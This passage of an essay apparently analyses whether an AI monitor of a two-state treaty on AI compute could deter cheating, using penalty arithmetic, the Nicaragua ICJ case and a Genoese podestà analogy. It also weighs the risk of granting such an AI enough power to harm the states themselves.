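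Nicaragua had no partner of that size. In 1986, the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had acted illegally by supporting rebels there and mining the country's harbours. The United States rejected the judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for it to comply. Steel tariffs also mattered less to the Bush administration than the conflict in Central America had to Ronald Reagan's.

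The same logic suggests roughly what A and B's AI could do. Suppose B would respond to a breach by A with penalties worth 6, and other countries would add penalties worth 7 if they believed that A had cheated. They would not take B's word for it, but if they trust the AI's finding, A's expected penalty rises from 6 to 13. Even without weapons or control over chips, the AI could therefore deter a breach worth 10 to A. It would make no difference to a breach worth 4, which B could deter alone, or to one worth 20, which A would commit anyway.

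Genoa's decline shows why this protection may not last. If the value of a breach to A is 8 today and grows by 20 percent a year, it passes 13 in the third year. A and B would have to raise the penalties as AI became more valuable, and a state that hoped to cheat later would resist the increases.

The two states could instead give the AI enough power to deter a breach worth 20. But the AI would then need to be able to do more than 20 of harm to A, and presumably to B as well, and a state facing that much harm could not safely defy it. This would remove much of the protection that Genoa got from its podestà's weakness.

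Earlier detection may deal better with the largest breaches. A forbidden run takes about 116 days with 10,000 chips. If the AI reports it on day 30 and B has enough chips ready, B can start its own run and finish 30 days after A. That shorter lead might be worth 3 to A instead of 20, and B's retaliation alone would outweigh it.
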